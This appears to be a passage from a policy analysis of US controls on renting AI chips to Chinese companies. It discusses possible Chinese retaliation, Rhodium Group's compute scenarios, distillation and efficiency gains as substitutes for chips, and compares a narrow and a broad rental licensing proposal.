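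China retaliated hard in 2025 but, at first, hardly at all in 2026. Beijing may value the truce too much to break it over rented chips, or it may be waiting. The suspensions of the rare-earth controls and the Affiliates Rule both expire on January 10, the suspension covering gallium and the other materials expires on January 27, and existing foreign rentals need licenses by February 17. Because the extensions are short, China can retaliate by letting a suspension lapse when its companies begin to lose their data centers. Anyone planning another broad control this winter should assume that retaliation is more likely than the calm in November suggests.

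### Rhodium's two futures

In *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, December 2, 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate the effects of two opposite policies. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power Chinese firms can use, whether owned or rented.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal under which Chinese companies rent AI chips through the large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and also withdraws the H200 licenses. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

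| American advantage | Rentals through US clouds | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows slowly, Chinese firms would have 20% as much computing power as the United States in 2030 under the deal and 6% under strict enforcement. If it grows quickly, they would have 33% under the deal and 20% under strict enforcement.

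If enforcement itself makes Chinese production grow fast, as the self-sufficiency argument holds, the right comparison is between the deal with slow growth and enforcement with fast growth. In these figures, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold in both cases, so strict controls would have gained nothing by then. If Chinese production would grow at the same speed either way, as Beijing's long-standing policy of replacing imports suggests, enforcement leaves the United States clearly further ahead than the deal does. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so the benefit of enforcement in 2030 is probably smaller than the scenarios show.

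The benefit in 2027 is much more certain, since new factories take years to build. Its value depends on the effects of "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Goujon and Reynolds write that Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect this to give the leader a decisive advantage soon. On that view, a twelvefold lead in 2027 justifies accepting serious drawbacks, even if China catches up somewhat by 2030. Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress, which makes the later years matter more.

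The ratios could also count some chips on both sides, because a chip in Texas that ByteDance rents is part of the American installed base and is available to a Chinese firm. Rhodium Group considers neither scenario the most likely outcome. It expects a muddled middle course, because fear of retaliation and changing influences in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. In both scenarios, it says, the United States first has to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals. An American offer to rent out chips on conditions is worth little to a customer that can get them elsewhere without conditions.

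### Substitutes that chip controls don't reach

A developer can also benefit from someone else's computing power through distillation. It sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It pays for the answers, or takes them through fake accounts, without acquiring the chips that produced them.

Training on those answers takes little computing. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token. Suppose a company collects 10 billion tokens of answers and uses them to train a model with 50 billion active weights:

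6 × 50 billion × 10 billion = 3 × 10²¹ operations

An installation at the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP would finish in under three hours, but it would take 10.6 years to complete a full training run of 10²⁶ operations. The answers, about 10 billion tokens, would cost $250,000 at an assumed $25 per million tokens.

A company that uses distillation must already have a capable model to improve, and producing that model takes a large training run. The company also needs chips to serve its users afterwards. Distillation mainly spares a developer the many experiments that leading developers run to discover how to get good answers.

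Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

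The second account fits how Chinese companies spend their money. Tencent probably wouldn't have agreed to pay $1.2 billion for B200s if it could get the same results from purchased answers. If the official is right, though, stopping distillation would do more per dollar than chip controls. That would be the job of the companies that sell access to models, which can check who their customers are and look for accounts that ask questions in bulk. Distillation is a common technique and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors.

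Better algorithms are the other substitute. CSIS expects China to look for methods that need less computing power, and export rules can't stop Chinese researchers from developing them. But American developers can also use any method that is published, and they have more chips to run it on. So efficiency helps China reach a given level of ability sooner, but doesn't by itself close the gap with the leader.

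### A narrow and a broad proposal compared

Both proposals concern rented chips, and both would need new powers from Congress to cover data centers in the United States. The narrow one, the frontier-scale threshold based on Tan's suggestion, would require a license once companies under one Chinese parent rent more than 7,100 B200s in the United States. The broad one would ban renting any advanced AI chip to a company headquartered in China, wherever the data center is.

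The figures use the central estimate that ByteDance rents 60,000 Blackwells in the United States and the November rental price of about $63,000 a year for a B300. They assume that BIS refuses every license and that customers replace none of the lost rentals.

| Criterion | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power denied in the United States | 132,000 H100-equivalents | 150,000, plus what smaller customers rent |
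| Computing power denied abroad | None beyond the November 2026 rule | Rentals below the threshold or under the recommender exception; nobody has measured these |
| Likeliest substitute | Several Chinese companies each renting just under the limit | Smuggled or Chinese chips |
| Lost sales | $3.3 billion a year | $3.8 billion a year in the United States, and more abroad |
| Compliance | Ownership checks on large customers | Ownership checks on everyone who rents an AI chip |
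| Diplomatic friction | Low, since the data centers are American | High, since foreign operators would lose even small tenants |
| Risk of retaliation | Moderate | Higher |
| Leverage left | The threat of a full ban | Very little |

On these numbers, the narrow proposal achieves 88% of the broad one's effect on ByteDance's American rentals without affecting small customers. That result depends heavily on how many chips ByteDance rents. The narrow proposal would deny it only 2,900 chips (29%) at the low estimate of 10,000, but 96% at the high estimate of 200,000. This uncertainty gives Congress another reason to get the cloud companies' figures first.

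The narrow proposal is the better first step unless one is convinced that the next year or two will decide the AI race. Its weakness is that several companies could each stay under the limit and still have a lot of chips between them. Nine Chinese companies renting 7,100 chips each would together have more than ByteDance is thought to have now. BIS could say in the rule that it will lower the limit if customers start renting just under it. Adding this warning would take almost no effort, and it would give Chinese companies a reason not to do so.
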